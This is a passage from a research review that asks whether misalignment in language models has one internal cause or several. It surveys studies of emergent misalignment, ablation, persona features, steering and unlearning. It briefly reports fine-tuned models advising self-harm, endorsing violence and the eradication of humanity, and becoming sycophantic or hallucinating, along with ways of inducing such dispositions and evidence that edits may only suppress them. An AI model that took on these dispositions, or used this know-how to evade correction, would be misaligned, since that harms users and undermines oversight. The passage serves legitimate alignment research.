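If ablating a component changes little, that is only weak evidence that the component does little. The name movers do most of the name-moving in the intact model, but deleting them reduces the lead by only about a tenth. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes this point formally and adds that the model may not need a component even if copying its activation from one run into another changes the answer, because other components may carry the same information.

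Comparing direct and total effects reveals whether anything has compensated, and a second round of ablations helps identify what did. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model. Deleting the backup makes a difference only after the main mechanism is gone. In GPT-2's name circuit, deleting the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing components one by one and adding up the results would therefore badly underestimate what the group does.

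Anti-reductionists can point to this circuit as a clear case of redundancy within a single model, since the behavior outlasts the mechanism that normally produces it. Reductionists can answer that the replacement is partial, as recovery from brain damage usually is, and that it has a mechanism of its own. Gong and colleagues found most of the known backups without labels. Deleting the documented backups along with the name movers also had little effect on the model's output for unrelated text. For this one behavior, then, engineers can find and apply edits that disable both the mechanism and its main replacements with little effect on unrelated text, contrary to the anti-reductionist's missing premise.

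The reply is less convincing where the compensating parts keep changing. For each token they examined in one Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that did most to offset the loss of a particular head. No neuron made the list for more than 16% of the tokens. An engineer who wanted to block this compensation would have to deal with many neurons, each of which matters only occasionally. But the engineer can leave alone any neurons that offset the loss only because they stop counteracting the head, since they don't produce the behavior once the head is gone.

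It is unknown how much of this applies to dangerous dispositions. The studies concern recalling facts, completing names, judging statements true or false and keeping to a topic. Almost any text trains a model to predict the next word, so training has many chances to build several components that help with prediction. A disposition to deceive might develop from far fewer examples and have no backups, or it might rely on the same general abilities and share their backups. To find out, researchers would have to ablate the components behind a deceptive behavior, measure how later layers respond, and then ablate again.

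## Do different training histories produce the same internal cause?

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers have studied its internal cause more closely than that of any other safety-relevant disposition. Many unrelated training sets produce it, so researchers can test whether different training histories lead to one internal cause or several.

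Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. The code alone doesn't explain this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. Measured rates of misalignment also depend heavily on the questions. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time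 on a wider set of 48.

Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. An engineer would want to know whether an edit that works on a model with one of these training histories will also work on models with the others.

### A direction that transfers

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues reported strong evidence of a common cause. They fine-tuned one released model on several narrow datasets. For each fine-tuned model, they subtracted the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. Nadaf reports that the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers.

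Soligo and colleagues then took the direction from layer 24 of one fine-tune and ablated it at every layer, which cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating it only at layer 24 cut them to 4%. Ablating the same direction in fine-tunes that had used other data and other training setups removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment. If two mechanisms count as different when an edit that disables one leaves the other working, these fine-tunes mostly share a mechanism. Soligo and colleagues added that the success of one direction doesn't rule out a more complex, multidimensional representation.

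In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the activations toward that fine-tune's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes.

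Next, the researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with what the original model would have computed. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. The researchers also copied the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tune into another. On average, the copied outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. These tests used only nine prompts, and more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained after the replacement.

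In both studies, the fine-tunes started from a shared checkpoint, or set of saved weights. If that checkpoint already contained a direction that made harmful advice more likely, each training run could have strengthened it instead of creating something new. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that directions transferred between model families still affected behavior but lost the specificity they had within one model.

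### Personas in GPT-4o

A model may learn many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones because they make bad answers more likely. A malicious character also behaves badly in other ways, which would explain why the misbehavior spreads.

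The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activity of 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features they judged most promising and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

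Steering toward this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. It also gave early warning, because the feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whether code or health advice, even though those models still scored 0% for misalignment.

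This is better evidence of a cause common to code and advice than similar directions would be, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, so the format of the fine-tuning data couldn't have shaped the feature. But the toxic persona was only part of the cause. Different datasets strengthened the ten features in different proportions, and insecure code had the most distinctive pattern. Obviously wrong advice tended to strengthen features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to strengthen one for understatement. Steering toward the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering toward a sarcasm feature did lead to more factual errors.

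### The challenge from insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the common direction depends on similar training data. In the medical, financial and sports datasets, people ask for advice and receive it. Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on such data with models fine-tuned on insecure code. They also changed the format of some datasets but kept the content, for example by turning a question about eligibility to donate blood into a coding task. They included another dataset that causes emergent misalignment, which consists of unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

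The table gives the cosine similarity, averaged across layers, between the misalignment directions of pairs of fine-tuned models. Each pair started from the same 32-billion-parameter model.

| Base model | First training set | Second training set | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
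| Qwen | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | The same medical content as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Format predicts these cosines better than content does. The direction for bad medical advice is closer to the direction for bad taste in music than to the direction for the same medical advice written as code. The pairs with low cosines also started from the same checkpoint, so sharing a checkpoint is not enough to make directions converge.

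Li and colleagues then tested whether an ablation developed on one model would work on another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

They also dispute the persona explanation. Across 12 fine-tunes, the further a prompt's activations were from those of the training data, the less harmful the answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They argue that a model that had adopted a general evil persona should be harmful everywhere. For comparison, they told four models in the system prompt to be evil. The average correlation was only −0.08, but individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the evil prompt and −0.65 for fine-tuning on insecure code, so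 the test doesn't distinguish the two in the model that Li and colleagues used for the ablations.

Distance from the training data may also affect when the disposition appears rather than what causes it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data appeared aligned until the prompt involved coding. A coding context could be part of the trigger for a persona that other training sets also strengthen.

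### What a cosine can show

A direction built from average differences captures everything that differs between misaligned and aligned answers. If a model's misaligned answers are shorter or contain more code, the direction will partly represent length or code. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their directions may include content and style. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that surface features of the data strongly affect both misalignment and its reversal. Much of the apparent speed of reversal disappeared when they controlled for response length.

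Suppose that two directions contain the same cause of misalignment, m, along with a part that reflects format, f₁ or f₂. Let all three have length one, with m perpendicular to both format parts:

v₁ = 0.6m + 0.8f₁

v₂ = 0.6m + 0.8f₂

Both directions have length one, so their cosine similarity is

v₁·v₂ = 0.36 + 0.64(f₁·f₂)

The same cause gives a cosine of 1 if the format parts are identical, 0.36 if they are perpendicular, and about 0 if they partly oppose each other (f₁·f₂ = −0.56). A cosine of −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code is therefore compatible with a common cause.

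Two directions can also have a high cosine without sharing a cause. Suppose their causes, m₁ and m₂, are perpendicular, but they share a format part that makes up 77% of each one's squared length. Their cosine would be 0.77, the same as for medical and financial advice.

Soligo and colleagues found a low cosine between two directions in the same causal process. A fine-tune's added weights wrote to the residual stream along a direction that had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Yet those weights caused the misalignment, and Soligo and colleagues concluded that this effect depended on the misalignment direction in later layers.

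Noise can also lower cosines. Insecure code is often a weak cause of misalignment, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models. A direction estimated from a few misaligned answers would be unreliable. This may not be the problem for Li and colleagues, whose four insecure-code models, including Olmo, averaged 28 out of 100 for harmfulness on a broad set of prompts.

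Another result suggests that the high cosines reflect more than a shared question-and-answer format. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on acceptable answers that led them to misbehave in other settings. Models that had learned to recommend keeping research data also recommended keeping app users' sensitive data. They used the same averaging method to find directions for misbehavior about privacy, gender equality and physical safety. All three training sets consisted of questions and answers, but the directions were nearly perpendicular. Those models misbehaved only in narrow areas, so the high cosines among advice fine-tunes may reflect something specific to broad misalignment.

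Keeping the text the same controls for format better. Before any fine-tuning on bad examples, Nadaf had a model read identical answers after a description of either a reckless or a careful speaker. The resulting activation differences overlapped heavily between code and three kinds of advice.

### Why an ablation might backfire

Ablation tests causes more directly than cosine similarity does, but Li and colleagues report no ablation of a random direction for comparison. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the rise to 15.28% came from something specific to insecure code or from disturbing the model.

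An ablation can also increase a behavior that the ablated direction promotes. In the two-dimensional model from earlier sections, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 4, adding more of r = (1, 0) raises the drive toward a false account. But on the activation h = (−2, 5.5), the drive is

w·h = 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 5.5 = 3.2

Ablating r changes the −2 to 0, which raises the drive to 4.4, and the model now gives a false account. The same effect could explain the Olmo result if the insecure-code direction partly represents code and prose answers have a negative component along that direction.

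Steering results are consistent with different training histories producing the same internal cause. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extracted directions from models fine-tuned on insecure code and on medical, financial and sports data, then added each direction to the same base model. All four made misaligned answers more common. These answers also contained fewer traces of code than misaligned answers from a model fine-tuned on insecure code, so the insecure-code direction seems to represent more than format. But the four directions could each cause misalignment without sharing a mechanism.

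Whatever the explanation, the insecure-code direction did not help repair the medical model. An engineer would need either a different direction or a way to isolate what the two models share.

### From features back to training data

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for persona features in four open models and then for the kind of text that might have created them. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers, then selected 126 features across the four models, mostly related to subjects such as jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. Steering toward about a fifth of these made an aligned model misaligned, while steering toward randomly chosen features almost never did. Steering toward one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most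 35% after fine-tuning.

A single model therefore has several features that can each produce misalignment on their own, though not all of the same kind. The three strongest in Gemma 2 9B led to megalomaniac declarations, rigid rules about gender and calls for mass mobilization. Steering away from the megalomania feature reduced misalignment to about 1% in the medical, legal and security fine-tunes, which supports a common cause within that model. But steering away from the strongest features in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to suppress misalignment across the three fields, so a feature that can produce misalignment isn't necessarily what produces it in a particular fine-tune.

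Vetter and colleagues next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the effective features. The top documents often involved villains, domination and coercion, or had a sarcastic tone. The ranking shows what kind of text the features respond to, but it can't show which documents created them because the models' pretraining data is not public.

They then fine-tuned models on some of these documents. Human-written text, cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts, produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, training on those pairs produced misaligned answers up to about 10% of the time, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents generally produced less misalignment (4.0% compared with 10.4%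 in Gemma 3). The content therefore matters, but so does either the question-and-answer form or something about model-written text.

Fine-tuning on the raw documents made the matching feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it didn't reliably produce a misaligned assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that successful fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role. If so, the format of the training data could determine how well the training works, even if code and advice draw on the same persona. Li and colleagues found that changing a dataset's format, but not its content, roughly halved the misalignment it produced.

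### One disposition or several?

All this assumes that the fine-tunes have the same disposition. Domingues and colleagues tested that by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets and measuring eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They scored each change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Some of these pairs had different base models, so the datasets may not account for all the difference.

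In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a single Qwen model on six datasets. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others identified as aligned AI systems.

If training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice produce different dispositions, we should expect different internal causes, so the difference in causes is not evidence of multiple realizability. This is the same problem as in Shapiro's corkscrew dilemma. A convincing case would be two fine-tuned models that misbehave in the same ways under the same conditions but need different edits to correct them.

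Reductionists can claim success for models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on advice data. A single direction accounts for most of the misalignment in these models, and an edit developed on one works on others. But reductionists can't assume that the edit will also work on a model fine-tuned on a different kind of data.

Anti-reductionists can claim that training history affects which edit works, even when two models start from the same weights. They can't conclude from the low cosines that insecure code has a separate cause. Even if each format did have its own cause, there might be only a few mechanisms to find.

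For an interventionist, "ablate the misalignment direction" is an ambiguous manipulation, because in the medical Olmo model one version left 1.30% of answers misaligned and the other left 15.28%. The toxic persona feature is a better candidate for higher-level control, at least in GPT-4o, because steering away from it reduced misalignment after training on either code or advice. To look for something similar in Olmo, researchers could build each direction from misaligned and aligned answers that match in format and length. They could then ablate each direction in both the code and the advice models and compare the results with ablations of random directions. If the matched directions worked in both models, the low cosine similarity was probably due to differences in format. If each worked only in its own model, engineers would need at least two edits.

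## Does an edit remove a disposition or only suppress it?

An edit that stops a model from misbehaving may have removed the disposition, or may only have stopped it from showing under the conditions tested. Engineers usually hope for removal. Research on factual knowledge gave an early reason to doubt that the way to achieve it is to find the part of the model behind the behavior and edit that part.

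### Finding a mechanism and choosing where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. To locate a fact, they added noise to the model's representation of the subject, which in this case cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations in a few neighboring layers at a time. By this measure, the model stored the fact in the layers whose restoration raised the probability of "Seattle" the most.

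Next, they overwrote each fact with a false one, trying the edit at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the measured location of each fact raised that figure only to 94.8%. Edits at some layers worked well for almost any fact, including facts the model seemed to store elsewhere. At layer 6, for example, edits achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, although many of the facts seemed to be stored in layers 16 to 20.

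An edit of this kind probably overrides a fact without erasing it. If the model stores the original fact in layer 18 and the engineer edits layer 6, the weights in layer 18 don't change.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar for truthfulness, which is closer to a disposition. They used probes to pick the 16 of their model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple steering worked much better at those heads than at 16 random ones, which suggested that the probes had found the right place. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads could make the model about as truthful as training across all its layers did, and none of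 the five had stood out in the probing.

An engineer can therefore get truthful answers without finding the mechanism behind the false ones, so truthful answers don't show that the mechanism is gone.

### What would count as removal

Removal leaves a model no easier to return to the behavior than one that never had it. This suggests a test. Let N(edited) be the number of training examples it takes to bring the behavior back in the edited model, and N(new) the number it takes to produce the behavior in a comparable model that never had it. Removal requires

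N(edited) ≥ N(new)

If the edited model needs 50 examples and the other needs 5,000, the edit left most of what matters in place.

Researchers have run tests like this mainly on unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving particular information, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In one version, they make a model unlearn two unrelated sets of facts, retrain it on the first and test it on the second. The retraining provides no information about the second set, so any facts the model recovers from it must still have been in the weights. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found that unlearned knowledge returns after modest further training, sometimes even when the training text is harmless. Knowledge that developers kept out of the original training data is much harder to add later.

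Knowledge is a capability, though, not a disposition. A model can know how to make a weapon and decline every request for instructions. The return of knowledge is also stronger evidence that an edit only suppressed it. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact from unrelated text, so if the fact comes back after retraining on such text, it was probably there all along. Retraining can, however, create a disposition the model never had. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model with no tendency to misbehave acquires one from a few thousand narrow bad examples. When a disposition returns after retraining, engineers therefore need to know N(new) before they can conclude that the edit had only suppressed it.

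### Blocking a persona during training

Nadaf's July 2026 study of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters is the most detailed study of whether an edit removes a disposition or only suppresses it. It builds on the differences between reckless and careful speakers described in the previous section. The directions of these differences form the persona subspace, which the model already had before any fine-tuning on bad data.

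Nadaf's experiments used a version called the carrier, which has up to four directions at each of three layers, out of 5,120 dimensions. Projecting the carrier out of the activations is directional ablation applied to several directions at once. Nadaf applied this ablation at every step while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, then turned it off before testing. Other experiments removed the carrier from a finished model, added its main direction to a model with no bad training, or kept the fine-tuning from writing along it.

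| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project the carrier out of activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Project it out of a finished misaligned model as it runs | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Add its main direction to the original model | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Project it out of the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | not tested |

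The first result also held for a model trained on reckless sports advice, where misalignment fell from 25.9% to zero. Training on the financial data a second time didn't bring the misalignment back. In the third experiment, misalignment rose steadily with the size of the added vector and reached 45.4% when the vector was 30% as long as a typical activation. At 50%, the model produced mostly incoherent text.

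The weight gradient is the changes that a training step would make to the weights. Filtering it stopped fine-tuning from teaching the trained matrices to write along the carrier, but the model became just as misaligned. One likely reason is that a matrix can write along another direction that a later layer converts into the carrier. If so, the model has many ways to write to the carrier, but the later layers that produce misaligned answers still depend on reading it. That would make the carrier the kind of bottleneck interventionists look for. The comparison with the activation experiments isn't exact, because Nadaf fine-tuned fewer kinds of matrix in the gradient experiments.

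Removing the carrier from a finished model cut misalignment by only 36%, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 52%. Nadaf suggests that the finished model may have other routes to misaligned answers, or that the operation may be too weak. Soligo and colleagues had more success with ablation on a fine-tune of the same model, which favors the second explanation. They took their direction from a misaligned model and deleted it at every layer, whereas Nadaf's carrier came from the original model and covered three layers.

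### What the zero does and doesn't establish

Nadaf had required in advance that the fine-tuned model keep the narrow behavior it was trained on, but the share of financial questions it answered in the trained, reckless way fell from 90.2% to zero, so a developer could have prevented the misalignment equally well by not fine-tuning the model.

A harmless fine-tune kept its narrow behavior completely under the same projection, but this may not show that the model could still learn, because Nadaf scored both narrow behaviors with the same alignment ratings used to measure broad misalignment. Anything that made all the answers look aligned would automatically produce scores of zero on reckless advice and 100% on good advice. Nadaf acknowledges that the study doesn't establish whether the projection blocked misalignment in particular or left the model unable to take on any character.

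The zero also comes from tests with the projection turned off. During training, the model may have learned to give reckless advice when the carrier was missing. Restoring the carrier, with its usual careful setting, could then have masked this disposition, as packing keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Testing the model with the projection still on would help to settle this, but none of the study's experiments did so. The experiments also didn't train the protected model further without the projection, so it is unknown how long the protection would last.

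The random comparison has a weakness too. It removed four random dimensions, the same number as the carrier has, but the model uses the carrier much more. Deleting another heavily used subspace might also have disrupted the fine-tuning. Finally, the work is by one author and tests only one model.

### Putting the direction back

Nadaf also tried to edit the weights directly and designed a test to tell removal from suppression. The test is based on the idea that if an edit has removed something the behavior needs, bringing the behavior back should take a stronger push.

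Nadaf started with the original model, with no bad fine-tuning, and removed the carrier from the output of six weight matrices, two at each of the three layers. Nadaf then added the carrier's main direction to the activations at increasing doses. A dose of 0.15 means that the added vector is 15% as long as a typical activation. At each dose, Nadaf measured the model's preference for prewritten misaligned answers over aligned ones as a difference in log-probability.

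The edited and unedited models both crossed the threshold for a clear shift at a dose of 0.15. The edited model was, if anything, more responsive, since its preference rose by 76.4 per unit of dose, compared with 62.9 in the unedited model. A random direction raised the preference by only 1.1 per unit and never crossed the threshold.

The behavior might also have moved to a new direction, which pushing along the old one wouldn't reveal. To check, Nadaf extracted the carrier again from the edited model and found about 97% of it inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. The rest of the network was still writing to that subspace, so there was no sign that a different representation had replaced the old one. Nadaf concluded that the edit had only suppressed the disposition.

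This kind of test is valuable because a model can behave perfectly in ordinary use and still fail it. However, Nadaf's version measured whether the edit made the model harder to corrupt than it had been originally, not whether the edit removed a disposition, since the edited model had never been misaligned. Suppose an engineer restored every weight in a misaligned model to its value before the bad fine-tuning. This would remove everything the fine-tuning had added, but the model would still fail the test because it would respond to the injected direction exactly as the original does.

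The edit also had little chance of passing. In the two-dimensional model from earlier sections, later layers read the drive toward a false account along w = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an edit stops the earlier layers from writing anything along r = (1, 0). If someone then adds αr to the activation, the drive becomes

w·(h + αr) = w·h + 0.6α

The drive rises by 0.6 per unit of α with or without the engineer's edit. The engineer could lower that rate only by changing the layers that read along r. Nadaf's edit mainly changed what six matrices write, and the test then supplied the missing direction from outside.

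Two other weight edits also failed. One was meant to remove the model's standing tendency toward misalignment but keep its ability to write villains in fiction, and it seemed to damage that ability more than the tendency. The other subtracted the persona component, which made up only about 0.3% of a misaligned model's weight changes, and didn't reduce misalignment more than it reduced the narrow behavior.

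These three failures are not fully independent, because all three edits translated the carrier into weights in the same way. Fine-tuning changes the weights mostly along other directions. In the matrices Nadaf examined, eight directions held 17% of the change, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. Nadaf did not try deleting those eight after training. Blocking them during training lowered the preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions, but it also cut the model's preference for playing bad characters on request from 9.3 to 3.5.

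Nadaf didn't retrain the edited models or have them generate answers, so the results show a change in the probabilities the models assign, not in the answers they would generate. A more direct test would edit a misaligned model, then fine-tune both the edited model and the original, from before it was misaligned, on the same bad data. Measuring how quickly each became misaligned would give N(edited) and N(new). This test would also detect mechanisms that pushing along one chosen direction can't reach.

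### Steering toward a trait to prevent it

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering. To keep a model from picking up a bad trait, developers add the trait's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

A numerical example shows why this could work. Suppose a model gives false accounts when its drive toward them is above 4. Its drive is now 3, and the fine-tuning data reward answers that need a drive of 6. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the drive to 6, so the model would give false accounts. If the developers add 2.5 by steering during fine-tuning, the training only has to add 0.5 through the weights. When the steering stops, the drive falls to 3.5 and the model doesn't give false accounts.

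By the same arithmetic, the more obvious approach of steering *away* from the trait during training can backfire. If the steering subtracts 2.5, the weights have to add 5.5 for the drive to reach 6. When the steering stops, the drive rises to 8.5.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misalignment direction. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% without steering to 49.7% with it in the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs, and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Steering along random directions left misalignment at or below the rates without steering. They suggest that training pushed the models further along the misalignment direction to compensate for the steering.

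Preventative steering avoids this problem, but it doesn't reliably prevent the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught them to be sycophantic or to hallucinate. Without steering, the models scored 89% to 100% for the trait they had learned. The table shows their scores after training with the strongest steering tested, and the success rate of attempts to get harmful help from the models trained to hallucinate.

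| Model | Sycophancy, with steering | Hallucination, with steering | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Most of the hallucination remained. The trait may have other mechanisms that training could still strengthen, or the data may have rewarded it more than the steering could offset. These results, each from a single training run, can't distinguish between these explanations.

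The effect on attacks was much larger. Training on hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and steering with the hallucination direction had the side effect of preventing most of that damage. Steering against sycophancy, however, raised the attack success rate in the Llama model from 8.2% to 11.9%, and raised the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests on another test from 42% to 59%. The models' scores on a standard knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these effects.

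### Closing one route and opening another

Training-time methods block one way of producing the unwanted answers but leave the bad data in place. Training on that data still reinforces those answers, so the model may learn another way to produce them.

Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues penalized any change along a trait's direction during fine-tuning, and the model came to represent the trait along other directions instead. In another 2026 experiment that Nadaf describes, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized a set of features linked to misalignment. The misalignment returned during a second pass through the data, which they attributed to other features or layers. These are the clearest cases so far of what anti-reductionists would predict, because blocking one realizer led to another forming during training.

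A penalty only discourages training from using a direction, whereas a projection prevents it, which may be why Nadaf's result survived a second pass. But training can still work around some projections. In the two-dimensional model, projecting out r during training leaves a drive of 0.8 times the second coordinate, so training can still reach a drive of 6 by raising that coordinate to 7.5. Projecting out w instead removes everything the later layers read, so training can't raise the drive at all and the model can't learn the rewarded answers either. This is consistent with Nadaf's model, which lost both the broad misalignment and the reckless financial advice.

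Developers would prefer the model to learn the narrow task without the trait. Chen and Arditi's 2025 post *follow up experiments on preventative steering* describes this as one of two pathways open to a model trained on narrow bad data. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to force the model onto that pathway. The researchers first fine-tune a model that becomes misaligned and find the directions that changed. A person picks out the directions that look related to unwanted concepts, and the researchers project them out while fine-tuning again. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this cut misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model. The human judgment matters because, as Nadaf notes, projecting out the most prominent directions without it also prevented misalignment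 but destroyed performance on the intended task.

Projection during training changes the activations that later layers receive and stops the learning signal from flowing back through the removed directions. Follow-up work separated these two effects in two models. Blocking the learning signal accounted for most of the method's effect in one model, while changing the activations was nearly enough on its own in the other. The same method may therefore succeed for different reasons in different models, which makes it harder to predict where it will fail.

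Drake and Eberstadt propose that blocking a direction sometimes helps and sometimes backfires because a malicious persona is an optional shortcut for learning to write insecure code. They measured how the training loss changed as they pushed the original 32-billion-parameter model toward the misalignment direction. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code, −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction. Low-rank fine-tuning, which can make only limited changes to the weights, relied on the shortcut, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. With full fine-tuning on the same data, the model learned to write insecure code directly, and the rate was 0.3%. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was almost zero because the shortcut was no longer useful.

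On this account, multiple realizability can help the engineer. A model can learn to write insecure code with or without a malicious persona, so blocking the persona steers training toward a less harmful way to do the same task. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt projected their direction out during low-rank training on insecure code, misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6% and the model kept the coding skill. Bad medical advice has no harmless way to be learned, because the harmful answers are themselves the task, so training either counteracts the intervention or fails to teach the task.

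This account is still an interpretation, drawn from one family of models. Nadaf suggests instead that steering backfires because it drives the persona component below zero, while projection only sets it to zero. In support, Nadaf points out that projecting out the direction reduced misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's medical model from 21.4% to 9.8%. But they applied the projection after training and the steering during it, so the experiments differ in timing as well as method.

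Developers can also remove the reason for taking the shortcut. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behavior, then leave it out when they use the model. Insecure code no longer suggests a malicious author if the user asked for it. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, inoculation cut misalignment from 4.75% to zero. Developers don't have to find a direction first, because training determines the mechanism. The behavior may still be there, however. Nadaf reports that other researchers have drawn it out of inoculated models with the right prompts. Nadaf also tried such a prompt on the model with the edited weights, but reports in the main text that the preference for misaligned answers crossed the threshold and in the appendix that it didn't.

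In gradient routing, developers choose part of the network in advance and arrange training so that examples of the unwanted behavior can change only that part, which they delete when training ends. They decide where the disposition's realizer will be instead of searching for it. This works only if they can recognize the relevant examples, since training on any they miss can create a second mechanism elsewhere, and only if the rest of the network doesn't learn the behavior from the part they intend to delete. They could check both conditions by retraining the model on the unwanted examples after the deletion and comparing how fast the behavior returns with how fast it appears in a model not previously trained on them.

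## Does greater capability multiply the mechanisms?

Most experiments described so far used models that are small by current standards. Engineers need to know whether controlling models through their mechanisms will get easier or harder as they become more capable. An anti-reductionist expects a more capable system to have more ways of doing the same thing. A reductionist can expect capable models to settle on the same few ways of representing the world, so that work on one model makes the next easier to control.

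### Scenarios in which mechanisms multiply

MoSSAIC makes the first forecast. Besides arguing from present models, it describes how two assumptions it finds behind much current safety research could fail in future models. The first, fixity of structure, is that the structure of networks will stay stable. The second, reliability of extrapolation, is that this structure will remain a reliable guide to behavior.

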